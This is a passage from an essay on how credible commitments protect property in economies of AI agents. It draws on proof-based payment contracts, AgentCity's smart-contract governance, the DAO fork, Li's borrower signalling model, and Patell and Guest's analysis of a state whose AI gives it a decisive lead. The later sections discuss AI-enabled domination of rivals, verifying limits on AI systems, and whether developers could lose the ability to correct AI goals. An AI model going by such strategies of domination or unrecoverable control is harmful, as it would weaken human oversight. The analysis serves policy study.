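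The owner can also switch off the machine. The theorem mainly rules out certain outcomes and does not guarantee that a payment ever arrives. Even the refund at the deadline depends on the machine still running, so someone who switched it off could leave the deposits locked up without sending any money to the wrong person.

A government could do more, since it could order the payment provider to hand over the account. The proof therefore protects owners from the AI, and to some extent from the company that runs it, much better than it protects them from the state where the bank and the computers are located. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance who is responsible for each assumption, and perhaps buy insurance, but a court would have to enforce those arrangements. So far the system covers one agent under one contract, and nobody has measured whether agents can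 find the proofs quickly and cheaply enough.

### Law on a shared ledger

Smart contracts are meant to remove the dependence on a single company. They are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep copies of and no single operator can alter alone. In *AgentCity*, smart contracts are the law of an economy of AI agents. The agents propose and vote on the rules, software carries them out, and the human owners answer for their agents and judge disputes. Hobbes thought that agreements needed a sovereign with the power to enforce them. A contract that moves the money itself would enforce an agreement without a sovereign.

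AgentCity does not go that far, however. Its foundational contracts set the limits on everything else, and although no agent can change them, the humans in charge can. An agent's property is therefore only as safe as those people choose to make it. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper by one of AgentCity's designers, describes a related platform with its own digital token. Participants stake tokens that they can lose for misconduct, and the platform taxes those who grow too dominant. These may be sensible rules, but they are powers to take property. (The platform shares its name with the foundation Ruan works for, which has an interest in seeing such designs adopted.)

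People can change a blockchain if enough of them agree, even when nobody is officially in charge. In 2016 an investment fund called the DAO, which existed only as smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, raised about $150 million in Ethereum's currency. That June somebody exploited a flaw in its code to move out about $50 million, using only steps the code permitted. In July Ethereum's developers released new software that moved the money to where the investors could withdraw it, and most users installed it. A minority rejected the change and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, so the blockchain split, or forked, into two.

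Most people regarded this as reversing a theft. But anyone who believed that the code was the whole agreement could call it confiscation, since the users had changed the terms of someone's ownership without that person's consent. Either way, the program did not bind its users, because they could install another one. An entry on such a ledger is protected because each user expects the others to leave it alone, and a constitution protects property in the same way in Weingast's model.

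That is still a real limit. The fork took weeks of public argument and the cooperation of most users, whereas James I could cut the price of a baronetcy on his own. But this limit protects popular owners best, because users who will rewrite the ledger to undo a theft might also rewrite it to take property from someone they dislike.

### A limit that customers cannot see

An enforcer might gain nothing from being unable to confiscate property, because its customers cannot tell that it is unable. The economist Hongcheng Li (2026) studies this problem in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, using the example of a borrower who offers investors an interest rate. If she defaults, a court gives the investors whatever she owns. A borrower who owns more has more to lose, so she can credibly promise more, but only she knows how much she owns.

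In Li's example, a borrower known to own 0.75 offers 50 per cent interest, attracts an investment of 0.5 and gains 0.25. A borrower known to own only 0.1 can credibly offer about 9 per cent and gains about 0.08. If investors cannot tell the two apart, both gain about 0.08. The rich borrower cannot stand out with an offer that attracts more money, because the poor one would copy it, take the money and default.

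Only a promise that even the poorest borrower would keep can last, because an arrangement in which investors go by the average borrower is unstable. Suppose four borrowers in five are rich, all five offer 50 per cent, and only the rich ones repay. Investors put in 0.2, a rich borrower gains 0.1 and a poor one gains 0.3, so both do better than 0.08. But a rich borrower could now offer slightly less than 20 per cent. A poor borrower would not switch to that offer even if investors trusted her completely, because she never pays the interest and would receive slightly less money. Investors should therefore conclude that whoever makes the offer is rich, and invest almost as much as before. The rich borrower's gain rises to about 0.16, so the old arrangement ends. The new one cannot last either, because the poor borrowers left behind would start to copy the lower offer.

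If this carries over to enforcers, customers will treat each one as if it were the least restrained they can imagine. Evidence would then help only if it ruled out the worst kind of enforcer, and raising the odds of honesty from 80 to 95 per cent would make no difference. This is an argument for open code and remote attestation, which can exclude any enforcer running a different program. Customers would trust a certified enforcer only as much as they would trust the worst one able to obtain the certificate.

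The result is probably too strong to take literally. It implies that one bad borrower in a million does as much damage as one in five. It also depends on a particular assumption about how investors interpret unexpected offers. And it concerns a single deal, whereas Philip II's bankers had dealt with him for years. Li notes that earlier papers on repeated relationships came to the opposite conclusion.

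### A state with a decisive lead

A promise of restraint is hardest to make credible when the state making it expects to become too strong for anyone to punish. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the possibility that the United States might develop AI that lets it overpower any rival. Rivals who feared for their survival might attack while they still could, so the United States would benefit from convincing them that it would hold back.

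A state might try to show good intentions by spending a large sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war now would cause each side a loss of 20, and that an aggressive state would gain 100 by dominating its rivals later, while a restrained state would gain nothing from dominating them. A restrained state would spend at most 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would spend up to 120 because it would also be buying its chance to dominate, so spending money doesn't prove that a state is restrained.

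A penalty that the state suffers only if it breaks its word works better, but here it must be at least 100. Embarrassment is unlikely to be that severe, since voters might not mind and foreign governments would have lost most of their influence. Patell and Guest consider keeping many of the country's AI chips abroad, where Americans could use them remotely and the host could destroy them after a betrayal. But a stake that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and a state able to overpower its rivals might take the chips back. William III kept his bargain partly because he needed more money from Parliament every year, whereas a state with a decisive lead might not need anything from anyone.

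Intentions can also change. Rivals may believe the present government's promise but doubt that its successor will keep it, or that the same people will keep it once they have more power than anyone has ever had.

The United States could instead try to remove the option, such as by building only AI that cannot or will not design certain weapons. Rivals would then have to verify that the AI systems they know about have these limits and that there are no secret systems, which might mean tracking computing hardware across the whole country. Even a limited AI could contribute to ordinary research that later proves useful for weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. These would have to make up much of the arsenal, and both sides would have reason to fool the sensors. A missile that disables itself over a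 rival's territory would be easier to build because it only needs to detect its own location.

Patell and Guest think that a convincing promise would be very difficult if rivals were certain of both the advantage and the intent to use it. Real governments would be less certain, so partial measures could be enough. If a rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 by being dominated, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. A measure that lowers its estimate from 30 to 15 per cent prevents the war, even though domination is still possible.

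### Promises that nobody can correct

People make mistakes when they write contracts. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match. The agent could prove that every step was allowed and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest that other AI agents could draft the clauses and look for such cases before anyone signs, which would catch some errors.

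*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists devices that enforce commitments and "rollbacks" that undo an agent's actions among the things an economy of agents will need. The two conflict when they apply to the same payment, because whoever can reverse a mistaken payment can usually reverse a correct one.

With powerful AI the mistakes could be much worse. To guarantee that every future American system respects other countries' borders, developers might have to give up the ability to change those systems' goals, and they may need that ability to fix a dangerous fault. Somebody could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. Patell and Guest raise a similar problem with automatic penalties, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the country strikes first. A false alarm would disarm a country that had not attacked. An override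 would prevent that, but an aggressor could use it too.

Hammond and colleagues warn that a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose a company threatens to erase a customer's records unless the customer pays 80. Losing the records would cost the customer 100, and erasing them would cost the company 10. The customer can refuse, expecting the company not to spend 10 for no gain. But if the company has handed the decision to a program it cannot stop, refusing costs the customer 100, so the customer pays. If the customer has also already bound itself never to pay, the program erases the records and both are worse off.

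Ciliberto and colleagues suggest requiring approval for some kinds of contract. Whoever grants approval would decide which promises other people may make binding, and would have power over everyone who needed a contract enforced.

A contract could also allow amendments. Parliament kept that power after 1688 and used it to make owners sell land for roads at a price that a commission could set. If every party must agree to an amendment, each can block one that would take their property, but each can also block a repair that the others need. If a majority is enough, it can take property from an owner without allies, as happened to whoever exploited the flaw in the DAO.
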